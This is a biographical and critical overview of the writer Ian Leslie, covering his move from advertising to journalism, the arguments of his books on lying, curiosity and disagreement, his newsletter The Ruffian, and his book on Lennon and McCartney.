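# Ian Leslie: from advertising to books on lying, curiosity and disagreement, and to writing about AI

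## How did Ian Leslie get from advertising to journalism?

Ian Leslie is a British writer on psychology, culture and politics. He is best known for three books on human behaviour (*Born Liars*, *Curious* and *Conflicted*), for *John & Paul*, his 2025 book about John Lennon and Paul McCartney, and for *The Ruffian*, an email newsletter he began in 2017. He started his career in advertising, and for years he wrote while working in that job. He shares his name with an older Australian television journalist known for *60 Minutes*.

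### A strategist in London and New York

An advertising strategist works out a campaign's message, its audience and why it might move them, before anyone writes or films an advertisement. According to Ian Leslie's website, he did this as a "creative strategist" for some of the world's biggest brands, at agencies in London and New York. A more recent biography, Oak Lawn Library Friends' *Ian Leslie*, uses the term "communication strategist" instead. Neither source names an agency or a client.

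Leslie mentions in *How the Mad Men Lost the Plot Again* (2025) that he started in advertising in the 1990s, when people in the business were still confident. He sums up its purpose as "We made famous stuff, and we made stuff famous." His example from the period is the Levi's jeans campaign, though he does not claim to have worked on it.

Leslie's writing career probably began in 2007, though it could have been 2008. In *Why Did I Start The Ruffian* (2026), he recalls that he began charging for the newsletter in 2021, and that the income made him a full-time writer and thinker, as he had dreamed of being when he began a writing career "fourteen years previously". But he also says that he spent four years on his first newsletter platform, from 2017, and then about a year on a second before he charged anybody. That would mean he began charging in 2022, and began his writing career in 2008.

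Leslie's early writing included a blog called Marbury, mostly about American and British politics. He gives no dates for it. He says Twitter "pretty much destroyed" it, along with most other blogs.

American politics was also the subject of his first book. *To Be President* (2009) follows the race for the White House over the twelve months up to 4 November 2008, covering Barack Obama's contest with Hillary Clinton, John McCain's unlikely comeback to win the Republican nomination, the arrival of Sarah Palin, and the financial crisis of the final weeks. It ends on election night in Grant Park, Chicago. A bookseller dates the 336-page paperback to 21 January 2009, while Quercus' *Ian Leslie*, an early biography from his next publisher, dates the book to 2008. Either way, it came out within about eleven weeks of the vote, so Leslie must have written much of it during the race.

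The literary magazine *Granta* ran an extract, and the broadcaster Adam Boulton praised the book for capturing the "drama and emotion" of Obama's run. By then Leslie was appearing regularly on Sky and the BBC as an analyst of American politics. Later biographies tend to leave the book out. The Oak Lawn list of his books "in order of publication" starts with *Born Liars* in 2011, perhaps because a campaign chronicle doesn't fit well with books on psychology.

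Leslie stayed in advertising while he wrote. Quercus described him as "combining careers in advertising and writing", and Hachette's *Ian Leslie*, a biography written after *Born Liars*, uses nearly the same words. So his change of career took around fourteen years, and it was never quite complete, since he still advises companies on workplace culture and communication. During those years he also created and presented *Before They Were Famous*, a comedy series on BBC radio, and co-hosted *Polarised*, a podcast about how people do politics now.

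### Writing about his own trade

Leslie's two careers overlapped most directly in November 2015, when the *Financial Times* published his long article "How the Mad Men Lost the Plot". It was about the advertising industry's response to the internet, a response Leslie thought had been a serious mistake.

He begins with the case for going digital, which seemed strong. A coffee company that buys a slot during *Coronation Street* pays to reach many people who never drink coffee, which advertisers called wastage. Online, they could aim only at likely buyers, count how often an advertisement appeared and sometimes trace a sale back to it. Social media added the promise of "engagement", meaning that customers would spread the message for free by sharing, voting and commenting. Finance directors, who had always been suspicious of advertising budgets, were delighted.

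Leslie uses Pepsi as a cautionary tale. In 2010 the company gave up its Super Bowl slot and put its television budget into the Refresh Project, which let the public propose good causes and vote online for the ones Pepsi should fund. Millions of people "liked" it on Facebook. Over the year Pepsi Cola and Diet Pepsi each lost about 5 per cent of their market share, and the brand went back to television. This is weak evidence on its own because it covers one company in one year. Pepsi also dropped the television advertising and launched the social campaign together, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from each change.

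The argument rests on *How Brands Grow* (2010), by Byron Sharp, a marketing professor at the University of South Australia. Sharp analysed sales data across many kinds of product and found that, in each, most of a successful brand's sales come from people who seldom buy it. The typical Coca-Cola customer buys it once or twice a year. If that is right, a brand can't grow by concentrating on its existing fans, which is what digital media do best. It has to reach people who are not interested in it, so that they think of it on the rare day when they want something of the kind. Sharp calls this "mental availability". Leslie sums up the argument as "In the wastage is the value." Each advertisement shifts the odds of a purchase by an amount too small for the buyer to notice, but over a whole population those shifts add up to millions of cans.

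On this view, engagement mostly doesn't matter, and he cited figures to support it. The research company Forrester found that about seven in 10,000 of a brand's Facebook fans engaged with its posts, and about three in 10,000 of its Twitter followers. A marketer at the drinks company Diageo told him that people don't want to engage with brands "because they don't care about them". Diageo had also found that it had run more than 20 slogans for Guinness in 15 years, but that the public could recall only "Good things come to those who wait", which had last run in 1999.

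His case for television as the remedy is a bit weaker. He relies on a 2013 study by Les Binet and Peter Field, who looked at the most successful British campaigns of the previous 30 years and found that the most effective had "little or no rational content" and that television was the best medium for emotion. Binet worked at the agency behind John Lewis's Christmas advertisements, and did the study for the IPA, the agencies' trade body. Agencies had reason to like the finding, though that does not make it wrong. Leslie also reported that 87 per cent of British viewing was still live, but that was in 2015.

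On the trade site Campaign Brief, one reader called *How the Mad Men lost the plot* the article of the year. Another remembered a fruit juice client who spent a whole year's budget on an app that told drinkers which farmer had grown their apples, and added that the brand no longer exists. A more sceptical reader pointed out that agencies had thin margins and a sound commercial reason to bring digital work in-house, even if they lost track of their ideas along the way. This complicates Leslie's picture of an industry that had simply been dazzled.

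The venture capital firm Balderton, which backs technology companies and so is hardly neutral, also replied to the article. In *AdTech* (2015), it said the article had "absolutely nailed" the change of mood in advertising, but it disputed part of the analysis. The headline mentioned both what Leslie got right and "what it completely misses".

Leslie republished the article in December 2025, for its tenth anniversary, and said few of his pieces had drawn a bigger response. He still thinks most people misunderstand how brand advertising works, including many of those who control the budgets. The "Again" in the new title suggests that he saw a relapse, and he writes of the industry's "existential crisis". Only paying subscribers could read his account of what had changed since 2015 and what he had got right and wrong.

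### Apps, hospitals and interrogation rooms

A year after the advertising article, Leslie wrote about a form of digital persuasion that does work. *The Scientists Who Make Apps Addictive* appeared in 2016 in *1843*, the *Economist*'s magazine (formerly *Intelligent Life*). It starts with the Harvard psychologist B.F. Skinner, who in 1930 put a hungry rat in a box with a lever that released food pellets. The rat first knocked the lever by accident, but soon learned to go straight to it. Skinner concluded that whoever designs the box can control behaviour, in people as much as in rats. From the late 1950s, academic psychology turned away from this idea and back towards memory and emotion. Leslie claims that the idea returned as a business tool called "behaviour design", with screens in place of Skinner's box.

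The founding figure is B.J. Fogg of Stanford University, whose workshop Leslie attended in Palo Alto. Fogg had shown technology companies how to build devices and apps that trigger particular actions. Later, as Leslie explained in *How Silicon Valley Hacked the Science of Human Behaviour* (2024), Fogg came to seriously doubt that they were using this knowledge responsibly. NextDraft's *Minding the Store* picked out the bluntest statement of the charge for its newsletter readers: emails, games and online forms "hack the human brain and capitalise on its instincts, quirks and flaws". Leslie thought the methods were often crude but becoming subtler and so harder to notice.

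Leslie's 2015 claim that online marketing barely touched anyone is compatible with his 2016 claim that apps were steering people by their instincts. A soft drink company with a Facebook page has to make people care about something they don't care about, while an app only has to prompt the next tap from someone already holding the phone. Leslie republished the piece on apps in April 2024, when a new book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had revived the argument over phone use.

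His work for the *New Statesman* took him further from marketing. *How mistakes can save lives* (Leslie, 2014) told the story of Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot whose wife, Elaine, went into hospital in March 2005 for a minor operation on her nose. Her airway collapsed within two minutes of the start. Three consultants spent 25 minutes trying to get a tube down her throat, although ten minutes without oxygen is about the limit before permanent damage and the guidelines for this emergency told them to stop and open the windpipe. The nurses could see that she was blue. One fetched the kit for a tracheotomy, the cut in the throat that might have saved Elaine, but the doctors did not acknowledge the nurse. Another phoned intensive care for a bed, and the doctors looked at her as if she was overreacting. Elaine Bromiley died on 11 April.

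Her husband worked in aviation, where an investigation would have been automatic, but he had to press for one into her case. When he read the report, he recognised a pattern he knew from his own industry. Leslie compares the operation to United Airlines Flight 173, whose crew circled Portland in December 1978 trying to work out whether the landing gear was down, until they ran out of fuel. The gear had been down the whole time, and ten people died. In both cases, experts fixed on the problem they thought they could solve and lost track of time, while junior colleagues hinted at the danger without quite stating it.

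Airlines responded to such crashes with crew resource management, a system of training and procedures that assumes people will make mistakes and makes the whole crew responsible for catching them. Leslie argued that hospitals needed the same approach, including checklists, the use of first names, rehearsals with a dummy patient, and surgeons who accept correction from nurses. In surveys of operating-room staff by the psychologist J. Bryan Sexton, 64 per cent of surgeons rated the teamwork in their operations highly, compared with 28 per cent of nurses.

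Leslie is careful to present flattening the ranks as only part of the answer. One surgeon said of the Bromiley case that there were "three very senior people in the room and no one in charge", so the team had suffered from too little leadership as well as too much deference. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the evidence that the health service was changing is thinner. It comes largely from people at the conference of the Clinical Human Factors Group, which Bromiley founded, and from one London children's hospital that cut its errors in moving patients to intensive care by studying Formula 1 pit stops. Leslie gives no national figures for improvement. He returned to the subject in October 2022, when he interviewed Bromiley for *FLASHPOINTS #9* (2022), and opened with two new cases of harmful practice, one of them at a mental health hospital near Manchester.

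Leslie's *Guardian* article of October 2017, "The Scientists Persuading Terrorists to Spill Their Secrets", is also about what people will say under pressure. It describes the work of a married couple, Laurence Alison, a forensic psychologist at the University of Liverpool, and Emily Alison, a counsellor, who study recordings of real police interviews. After negotiating permission with the counter-terrorist police, Leslie watched one recording with the Alisons. He changed details to protect the officers but quoted them and the suspect verbatim.

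The Alisons found that putting more pressure on suspects makes them less likely to talk, as Laurence Alison explains in the University of Liverpool's *How do you persuade a terrorist to ‘spill the beans’?* Interrogations in film and television suggest the opposite. A good interviewer tells suspects that the choice to speak is theirs alone, and means it. Alison says tricks won't work: "You have to be genuinely curious." This probably appealed to Leslie, who had published a book on curiosity three years before.

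The security writer Bruce Schneier (2017), in *The Science of Interrogation*, recommended the article as "fascinating". Longform, a site that collects long articles, lists it on its *Interrogation* page next to an American report from the previous year on detectives who had also learned to let the suspect do the talking. Leslie had written that the Alisons were "quietly revolutionising" their field, which may give them too much of the credit. Penguin's *Emily Alison* page prints the phrase as praise for *Rapport*, the couple's own book. In *Conflicted*, Leslie used what he had learned from interrogators.

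## What do Born Liars, Curious and Conflicted argue?

Leslie's three books on human behaviour defend things that people tend to disapprove of or neglect: lying, learning facts and having arguments.

### *Born Liars* (2011)

Leslie means the subtitle of *Born Liars*, *Why We Can't Live Without Deceit*, almost literally. He argues that lying is central to who people are, not "a bug in the human software". He thinks humans evolved as deceivers and owe part of their intelligence to deceit.

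The idea that lying and intelligence evolved together comes from the study of other primates. In 1983 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten began to notice baboons in South Africa's Drakensberg mountains tricking one another. Scientific American explains that a mirror orchid deceives by its appearance and a hog-nosed snake by a fixed routine, whereas primates change their tricks depending on who they are with. Byrne and Whiten used many observations of primate deception to support their "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis that primates became so clever mainly because they had to deal with one another.

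Leslie extends the argument from the great apes to humans. According to the BBC's summary, reprinted in Dyslexia Untied's *Born Liars Podcast* (2011), becoming human took more than being the best forager or builder. According to Jim's Book Reviews' *Born Liars* (2011), larger groups set off an "arms race" of deception and detection. An animal that can mislead its rivals gets more than its share. This favours rivals who can detect the deception, which in turn favours subtler deceivers. Over many generations, this competition leads to larger brains.

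Between the ages of two and four, children lie mostly to escape punishment, and they do it badly. At some point between three and a half and four and a half, they become much better at lying and keener to do it. According to the Deccan Herald's summary of Born Liars, a child who lies well has to know the truth, invent a coherent false story, keep both in mind while telling only one, and track what the listener is probably thinking and feeling. Psychologists call this last ability "theory of mind". Children lie most at around four and usually lie less in their first school years, as they find that liars lose the trust of teachers and friends.

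In *The Surest Way To Make an AI Lie*, Leslie describes a "peeking game" that Victoria Talwar, a developmental psychologist at McGill University, uses to test children's honesty. A child faces the wall and tries to name a toy from its sound. The researcher leaves the toy in the room and goes out, then comes back and asks what the toy is and whether the child peeked. Most children peek, so the interesting part is whether they lie about it, and how well. In *Born Liars*, Leslie drew on Talwar's comparison of two West African schools, and he returned to that comparison when he wrote about AI.

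Other researchers have found that cleverer children lie more. In *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, the biologist Robert Trivers told Cook about a similar experiment in which especially bright children lied 100 per cent of the time and slow ones 65 per cent. An article archived on News Sniffer reports that toddlers who lied about peeking scored up to ten points higher in verbal IQ than those who didn't.

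These results support Leslie's claim that lying takes intelligence, but not his stronger claim that lying made the species intelligent. Talwar told Trum that lying is "almost a by-product" of coming to understand that other people have different thoughts, which would mean the understanding comes first. Leslie relies on the evolutionary story for the stronger claim, and that story is much harder to test. Animals in large groups benefit from cooperating as well as from deceiving each other.

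People are poor at spotting lies, which is another problem for the arms race idea. In the studies archived on News Sniffer, social workers, teachers, police officers and judges watched films of children who were either lying or telling the truth. Neither they nor the children's parents could consistently pick out the liars. Part of Leslie's explanation, in the radio version summarised in BBC's *Born Liars*, is that people expect liars to mumble or look embarrassed, when many are fluent and charming. Machines haven't solved the problem either, and the BBC says the polygraph's reputation has been "more effective than the machine itself".

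Leslie argues that people couldn't simply give up lying, partly because the abilities behind it also produce things they value. In *Are Artists Liars?* (Leslie, 2011), an essay that came out of his research for the book, he argues that lying and storytelling have a common root in the brain. In *Fabulous at Lying*, he retells a case that the neurologist Antonio Damasio published in 1985, of a middle-aged woman whose strokes had damaged her brain. She could still speak coherently, but when Damasio asked her about the Falklands War, she described a blissful holiday on the islands, with long walks and shopping for trinkets. When he asked what language people spoke there, she replied, "Falklandese. What else?" She apparently had no wish to deceive anyone, so this wasn't a lie in the ordinary sense, but it suggests that the brain can go on producing plausible stories after it has stopped checking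 them against reality.

Leslie also thinks that people deceive themselves more than they deceive anyone else, and he looks at the role of lies in health, politics and war. He discusses the old dilemma of the murderer at the door, in which an honest answer would endanger someone's life. Anyone who would lie to the murderer has to accept that lying isn't always wrong.

The philosopher Julian Baggini, who reviewed the book in Prospect's *The whole truth* (2011), agreed with that much but thought truthfulness involved more than not lying. An estate agent can correctly say that a house is 307 metres from the shop while omitting that the direct route is blocked and the walk takes half an hour. Baggini's more serious point was about theory of mind, the ability to see through another person's eyes. It makes lying possible, but it also lets people imagine being lied to, which gives them a reason not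 to lie. Leslie can accept this and keep his thesis, but he can't then use the evolutionary argument to settle how much lying is acceptable.

Church Times' *The lie direct* (2016) later objected to Leslie's suggestion on BBC radio that parents should celebrate a child's first lie as a sign of theory of mind. It argued that a first lie is usually just "no" when the answer is yes, and may need only an instinct for self-defence. That seems right about first lies, and Leslie's account in *Born Liars* puts the real change at about age four.

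Most reviewers liked *Born Liars*. Its Canadian publisher, House of Anansi, quotes only the kindest remarks on its page for the book, including David Dobbs of *Wired* calling it "stuffed full of interesting studies". The *Globe and Mail* put it among its top 100 books of the year.

### *Curious* (2014)

In *Curious*, Leslie argues that curiosity grows out of knowledge, because people have to know something about a subject to notice what they don't know. He rejects the usual view that people are curious because they are ignorant and that filling a child's head with facts gets in the way. Only somebody who has learned that four slave states stayed in the Union during the American Civil War can wonder why they did. The answer then supplies more facts, which reveal further gaps in that person's knowledge. Leslie restates the case in a later essay, *Answer Machines*, where he says that people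 talk about "sparking" curiosity but that "sparks are useless without kindling".

Leslie distinguishes three kinds of curiosity, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Curious*. Diversive curiosity is attraction to anything new. Epistemic curiosity is deeper and more disciplined, and keeps someone working at a subject. Empathic curiosity is about what other people think and feel. Babies start with a good deal of diversive curiosity, and whether it develops depends on the adults around them. The Maclean's article *The internet is promoting the wrong kind of curiosity, Ian Leslie writes* cites a Harvard estimate that children ask 40,000 "explanatory" questions between the ages of two and five, or more than 35 a day. Children ask more questions when they get answers.

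Leslie argues against Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote in *Émile* that a child should have "no verbal lessons" and learn from experience alone. Rousseau wanted early studies to include only what naturally attracts the child. Leslie hears the same idea in TED talks and think tank reports by people who believe they are describing the future. They say schools should teach creativity and problem-solving, since anyone can look up the facts. Leslie replies, as quoted in the Kirkus review of *Curious*, that "the very foundation for such skills is memorized knowledge". He uses an example from David Hume to make a similar case about creativity: neither gold nor a mountain is very interesting, but a person who knows about both can imagine a gold mountain.

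Leslie calls the other side's story "not wholly wrong", agrees that nobody can predict which skills people will need, and shares the worry that schools take the joy out of learning. He also accepts that an ignorant person can get lucky with a question, like the boy in the tale of the emperor's new clothes. By knowledge he means information "authentically understood", which is a demanding standard. A pupil who can recite dates without knowing what happened has little knowledge to feed curiosity. A follower of Rousseau could fairly say that the dispute is then about how children come to understand things, and that Leslie has conceded part of it.

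The evidence that knowledge and curiosity go together also leaves doubt about which comes first. Curious people read more, and so know more. Each probably increases the other, which would still support Leslie's conclusion that schools shouldn't play down facts.

His claim that curiosity is in decline is less well supported. He blames the internet, and Scientific American's *Book Review* quotes his claim that "Digital technologies are severing the link between effort and mental exploration". Search engines satisfy diversive curiosity so quickly that it may never turn into the epistemic kind. That is plausible, but showing it would require some measure of curiosity over several decades. Publishers Weekly referred to the "supposed recent decline".

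The same reviewer found the book "curiously uninspiring" and said that Leslie drew on science and history "superficially". Leslie's own page for the book quotes much warmer reviews. The *New York Times Book Review* says he is "at his best when considering how socioeconomic conditions impede curiosity", and *Scientific American Mind* calls him "refreshingly commonsensical". More recently, Liberty Fund, which publishes the podcast *EconTalk*, described his view of the changes that curiosity brings as "rosy".

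Leslie returned to the subject on 5 February 2026, in an episode of his podcast *The Ruffian* for paying subscribers. His guest was Carl Hendrick, a former English teacher in London who is now a professor at Academica University of Applied Sciences in Amsterdam and co-wrote *Instructional Illusions*. Leslie's position had, if anything, hardened. He wrote that the case against fact-based lessons, rote learning and children sitting in rows was "almost completely unsupported by evidence", whether from school systems around the world or from cognitive science. He also listed "why intrinsic curiosity is overrated" among the topics. This is surprising from the writer of *Curious*, but it fits his argument well enough, since he never thought that a child's spontaneous interests were a sufficient guide to what to teach. Hendrick largely shares his view, so the conversation did little to test it.

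### *Conflicted* (2021)

Leslie dislikes confrontation. He told Roell in *The best books on Disagreeing Productively* that he first thought he was writing a book about how to make conflict go away. He had been watching, and sometimes joining, futile arguments on Twitter. His research persuaded him that the bigger problem was people like himself, who see such arguments and decide to avoid disagreement altogether.

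Faber published the book in Britain as *Conflicted: Why Arguments Are Tearing Us Apart and How They Can Bring Us Together*. Harper Business published it in America with the subtitle *How Productive Disagreements Lead to Better Outcomes*. A later author biography on the bookseller Alibris's site lists the book as *How to Disagree*.

His main claim is that people reveal information in arguments that they otherwise hide out of politeness. Some of his evidence comes from research on couples, which he explained to McKay in *Getting Along Is Overrated*. Psychologists film a couple alone in a laboratory discussing something they have long disagreed about, then follow the relationship for months or years. Leslie says that couples who were quick to have heated rows were more likely to be happy and to stay together. Earlier researchers had concluded that arguing was harmful because separated couples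 told them they used to argue a lot. One of the psychologists from the newer studies told Leslie that "Conflict is information". Partners find out what the other really thinks during a row, and couples who never argue may go on for years with an outdated idea of each other.

People may argue more freely because they feel secure in their relationship, so this research can't show that a quiet couple would be happier if they started shouting. Leslie doesn't recommend screaming, and he agreed with McKay that contempt ruins an argument.

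In *Conflicted*, Leslie makes a parallel case about groups, based on *The Enigma of Reason* by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They argue that reason evolved for arguing with others, and that this is why people notice evidence for what they already believe and overlook the rest. This bias can still help a group find the truth, because if each person makes the strongest case for their own side, the group can compare the cases and throw out the weak ones. Leslie said in The Browser's *Ian Leslie on creating the adversary you want* that this works only while everyone keeps some sense of a shared goal. *Born Liars* (2011) and *Conflicted* (2021) both trace intelligence to living with other people, but Leslie's emphasis shifted from outwitting them to cooperating with them.

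Leslie thinks that arguing is useful, but that it often goes wrong because every tense conversation has two levels. The content level is whatever the people say they are arguing about, such as who takes out the rubbish. Underneath is the relationship level, where each wonders whether the other likes and respects them. Until they settle that, they can't get far with the content. This is especially hard online, where strangers have only each other's words to go on, so Leslie advises people to disagree face to face or by video where they can.

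Leslie learned how to handle the relationship level from people who have difficult conversations for a living. A good hostage negotiator spends the first few minutes making the hostage-taker feel more secure, for example by thanking them for staying calm, before discussing how to get the hostages out.

The interrogators' lessons come mostly from Laurence and Emily Alison, whose work Leslie had described in the *Guardian*. According to his article, as Schneier quotes it, they had access to more than 1,000 hours of police tapes and analysed hundreds of interviews with terrorism suspects. They scored 150 variables, according to another extract in *The latest interrogation technique* (Huffman, 2017), including the suspect's tactics (such as silence or humming), the interviewer's manner, and the amount and quality of the information obtained. The data are unusually rich, and the suspects were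 real. But nobody assigned suspects to interviewers at random, and a suspect who was already inclined to talk would have made any interviewer look skilful. Leslie's remark to McKay that suspects open up "nine times out of 10" sounds more like a figure of speech than a finding.

In *Conflicted*, Leslie (2021) turns all this into ten rules. The first is to connect with the other person before disagreeing, and the last, which he calls the golden rule, is to "be real". Three more are "get curious", "make wrong strong" and "only get mad on purpose". The remaining five are easier to follow with an example.

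The advice to "let go of the rope" comes from Laurence Alison. If a suspect puts his feet on the desk, hoping to start a tug of war, an officer who orders him to take them down has joined in. It is better to tell him he can keep them there if he likes. Outside police interviews, people have to resist the urge to correct others, which Given (2021), in *The art of disagreeing*, calls the "righting reflex". Given suggests vaccines as an example.

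Suppose a man tells his sister that he won't have a new vaccine because the regulator hasn't given it final approval. If she says that he is being ridiculous and that it is perfectly safe, he will also hear a claim that she is cleverer than he is. He can't accept that the vaccine is safe without seeming to accept that claim too, so he resists. To let go of the rope, she says that the decision is his and asks what worries him about the approval. He might think the company cut its trials short, or he might distrust doctors because of something that happened years ago, and these worries need different answers. She can also admit to having been wrong about the pandemic herself, as Leslie thinks nearly everyone has been. Then she tells him plainly why she disagrees. He may still refuse, but he can now change his mind without losing a contest with his sister. The method fails if she is only pretending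 to be interested, and a busy doctor may not have time for it.

Leslie illustrates "give face" with Nelson Mandela. In 1993 Constand Viljoen, an old general, promised a rally of about 15,000 armed white supremacists that he would lead a bloody fight for a separate state. Mandela invited him to his house, opened the door himself and served him tea with the right amount of milk and sugar. He then told Viljoen frankly how much harm apartheid had done to him and his family. Viljoen later disarmed his followers and took part in the democratic process. Thirteen years afterwards he told the journalist John Carlin that he had begun to change his mind when Mandela poured the tea. The story relies on Viljoen's own memory of why he changed course, and Given points out that Mandela also had international support.

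Leslie illustrates "check your weirdness" with a failed negotiation. During the siege near Waco, Texas, in 1993, FBI negotiators talked for many hours with the Branch Davidians, a religious community. The FBI saw the practical problem of getting armed people out of a building safely, while the Davidians believed they were living through the Book of Revelation. According to Publishers Weekly's *Conflicted* (2020), Leslie thinks the FBI could not "see its own culture". Two religious scholars made some progress by speaking to the Davidians in biblical terms, but by then the FBI was running out of patience, and the siege ended in disaster.

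"Disrupt the script" draws on laboratory work by Peter Coleman of Columbia University, who recorded pairs of people discussing contentious issues. Pairs whose conversations went badly repeated the same arguments in the same tone. The better conversations were more varied, with flashes of anger and some laughter. Leslie advises breaking the pattern with a joke or by unexpectedly agreeing with something. Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it, is a good example of "share constraints". Its moderators enforce a few simple rules, including that nobody may be hostile or keep repeating a point that someone has already answered.

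Most reviewers found the advice useful but were less sure how widely it could apply. One reviewer of *Conflicted*, quoted on Book Marks, disagreed only with Leslie's optimism and wondered whether such polite debate belonged to an age when a few wealthy pundits did all the talking. Leslie is less optimistic about the internet than that suggests, since he told McKay that productive conflict would always be hard on social media.

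Leslie had raised a similar worry himself. Given quotes him fretting that the whole book is "so… polite", and notes that he knows marginalised people are tired of being told to listen to their oppressors. Leslie defends civility as only the minimum needed to get an opponent to talk back, and says people who know each other well can do without it. He accepts that some people are impossible to engage with, but thinks most of us overestimate how many, especially when we are short of sleep.

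## How did The Ruffian begin, and how did it lead to John and Paul?

By 2017 Leslie's blog, Marbury, had ended, and he missed having somewhere to write. He wanted to try out ideas "without smoothing off the edges", at more length than a tweet allowed and with less polish than a magazine article required. That roughness gave his newsletter its name, *The Ruffian*, a pun on "rough Ian" that he calls excruciating. He had seen the journalist Helen Lewis send a newsletter through TinyLetter, so he tried it too, though he assumed he was too late.

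The early issues were mostly what Leslie calls Rattle Bags, collections of links and odd facts from the week. He already had a following on Twitter, where it was easier to share links then, and within a year the newsletter had a few thousand readers, though it earned him nothing. In *We're here tonight and that's enough*, at Christmas 2018, he thanked readers for the kind notes that kept him going when he wondered "whether it's worth the faff".

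Leslie probably spent three years on TinyLetter before moving to the publishing platform Substack in the summer of 2020. He sent his first Substack issue, *How can you look at me*, during the protests over George Floyd's death and before Joe Biden had picked a running mate. Around November 2021 he announced that he would start charging, in a post that mentions an article he had written for the COP26 climate summit and calls the newsletter four years old. In January 2026 he recalled spending four years on TinyLetter, but that would leave no room for a free year on Substack, so the four years are probably the whole time he worked for free. This also makes 2007 the more likely start of his writing career. He guesses, with a question mark, that he had perhaps 20,000 readers when he moved.

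### What readers pay for

Leslie told his readers in 2021 that he could no longer justify the hours he spent on The Ruffian without payment. He asked for £4 a month or £40 a year, with half off for anyone who signed up within a week, and offered a £72 tier that came with signed copies of his books. By spring 2025 the top tier cost £90. At first he meant to keep the longer pieces free and charge for most of the rest, including his notes and links, but non-paying readers now often get only the opening of a long essay.

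Charging for the newsletter let him write full time, and it also made him work harder on it, because he felt he had to justify the price. He says he has no real system beyond a list of half-ideas that each need another to match, and a weekly deadline he set himself. He sometimes panics on Friday about what to send on Saturday, and he thinks those pieces often come out best.

A typical issue has one longer opinion piece, followed by notes on other stories and a selection of links, which some readers like best. In *A Ruffian Sampler*, Leslie (2022) showed newcomers the range by picking out essays on Bayesian reasoning, the case for the monarchy, varieties of stupidity, and the wartime clash at Bamber Bridge, where English villagers encountered American racism. Most readers are in Britain, with a good share in the United States, Europe and India.

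Leslie next added interviews. In *2021*, published at the end of that year, he promised paying subscribers a series of dialogues with "Very Clever People" on difficult subjects. This was evidently FLASHPOINTS, which began early in 2022 with the gender gap in mental health and went on to cryptocurrency, immigration and whether NATO was to blame for the war in Ukraine. The interviews are numbered up to twelve, in 2023, though Leslie's *Sitemap* for 2022 has no number seven. In December 2024 he added a podcast. In its first episode, *James Marriott on Jordan Peterson*, he admitted that conversations with interesting people were "not the most original concept". Later guests included the pollster James Kanagasooriam, on how far British voters feel able to change anything, and the *Financial Times* journalist Jemima Kelly, on a London garden party for the American far-right writer Curtis Yarvin.

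In 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed The Ruffian as having "thousands of paid subscribers" and 406 issues, published about twice a week. The newsletter's archive fits that frequency, with twelve items between 11 November and 27 December 2025. At the original price of £40 a year, 2,000 subscribers would bring in £80,000 annually before Substack's cut, but Leslie has run discounts and the real income could be well above or below that.

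The usual advice to newsletter writers, including from Substack, is to find a niche. Leslie ignored it, and joked in 2021, "le niche, c'est moi". By 2026 he had a theory of why ignoring the advice hadn't hurt him. He thinks successful newsletters offer something readers can't get elsewhere, either information, on Chinese politics or home decoration for example, or a voice, "a particular way of processing the world". Many do some of both, but he puts his own mainly in the second group.

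The theory is sensible but hard to test, because anyone can say after the fact that a successful generalist had a distinctive voice. Leslie's other lesson is that it is never too late to join a bandwagon. When he joined this one, though, he already had a Twitter following, and Twitter still sent readers to other sites. A writer starting today would not have the second advantage.

### The essay that became a book

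During the lockdowns of 2020 Paul McCartney announced a new solo album, *McCartney III*. Leslie worked out that McCartney had been writing songs for 64 years, and that one of the earliest was "When I'm Sixty-Four". That gave him an excuse to write a piece he had spent years making notes for. He didn't offer it to a magazine, because he doubted that anyone would publish a 10,000-word argument for McCartney's musical talent.

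In *64 Reasons To Celebrate Paul McCartney*, Leslie (2020) complains that people in Britain talk about McCartney like "a light entertainment celebrity who once hosted a game show". Drawing on the historian Erin Torkelson Weber, he traces this to the young male rock critics of the 1970s, who took their view of the Beatles from John Lennon. Lennon gave long and very entertaining interviews, while McCartney gave few. The critics came to see Lennon as deep and radical, and McCartney as a shallow writer of pretty tunes. McCartney's contented family life also counted against him, because critics expected rock stars to despise domesticity.

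Leslie counters this with the music. McCartney recorded "I've Just Seen a Face", the Little Richard-style screamer "I'm Down" and "Yesterday" on a single day, 14 June 1965. Leslie also defends McCartney's bossiness in the band's last years, saying it's "not why the Beatles split up; it's why they stayed together". He points out that Lennon and George Harrison made fewer and weaker records once McCartney was no longer pushing them. This fits his claim, but there are plenty of other reasons they might have slowed down, including wealth and exhaustion.

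The essay went viral within 24 hours, mainly through Twitter, and by 8 December users of the discussion site MetaFilter were arguing about it under the heading *64 Reasons to Celebrate Paul McCartney* (2020). Some readers told Leslie they had cried. Praise from established Beatles writers mattered more for what followed, because he had no credentials in music and their praise made him feel entitled to write about the band at length. He also had material left over, having cut most of what he wanted to say about McCartney and Lennon. Beatles Radio's *Ian Leslie takes a fresh look at the Beatles* (2025) quotes him telling readers that the subject "is a book in itself".

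Leslie first planned a book closer to his earlier ones, on something like what the Beatles can teach us about creativity. In *How To Write a Book*, he explains that he dropped the idea because going from "Strawberry Fields Forever" to a laboratory experiment "risked bathos". A friend in publishing told him that Lennon and McCartney were an interesting area but not yet an idea. In mid-2021 he talked about McCartney "in twelve songs" on a Beatles podcast, and realised he could tell the story of the partnership the same way. The historian Tom Holland, who had once given up writing vampire novels to write about Rome, told him he had to do it.

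Leslie wrote the proposal for *John and Paul* without telling his agent or his editor. He expected publishers to turn it down and wrote it only so that he wouldn't regret not trying, which made it the first proposal he had enjoyed writing. Faber bought the book in 2021. According to The Bookseller, Faber took the British and Commonwealth rights, and Celadon Books won the American rights at auction. Both planned to publish in autumn 2024, which is probably why some sources give that year. The book came out in Britain on 27 March 2025 and in the United States on 8 April.

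He sold it as *A Love Story in 23 Songs*, one for each year the two men knew each other. He soon found this too restrictive, dropped the number from the title and ended up with 43 chapters. Some coverage still gives the old figure.

Leslie's second long Beatles essay, *The Banality of Genius*, came after the sale. It is about *Get Back*, Peter Jackson's eight-hour documentary on the band's sessions of January 1969. The technology blogger John Gruber recommended the essay on 30 January 2022 and called it one of his favourite takes on the series. Leslie describes a band that needs somebody to make decisions and resents anybody who does: "Paul has power without legitimacy; John has legitimacy but no longer wants power."

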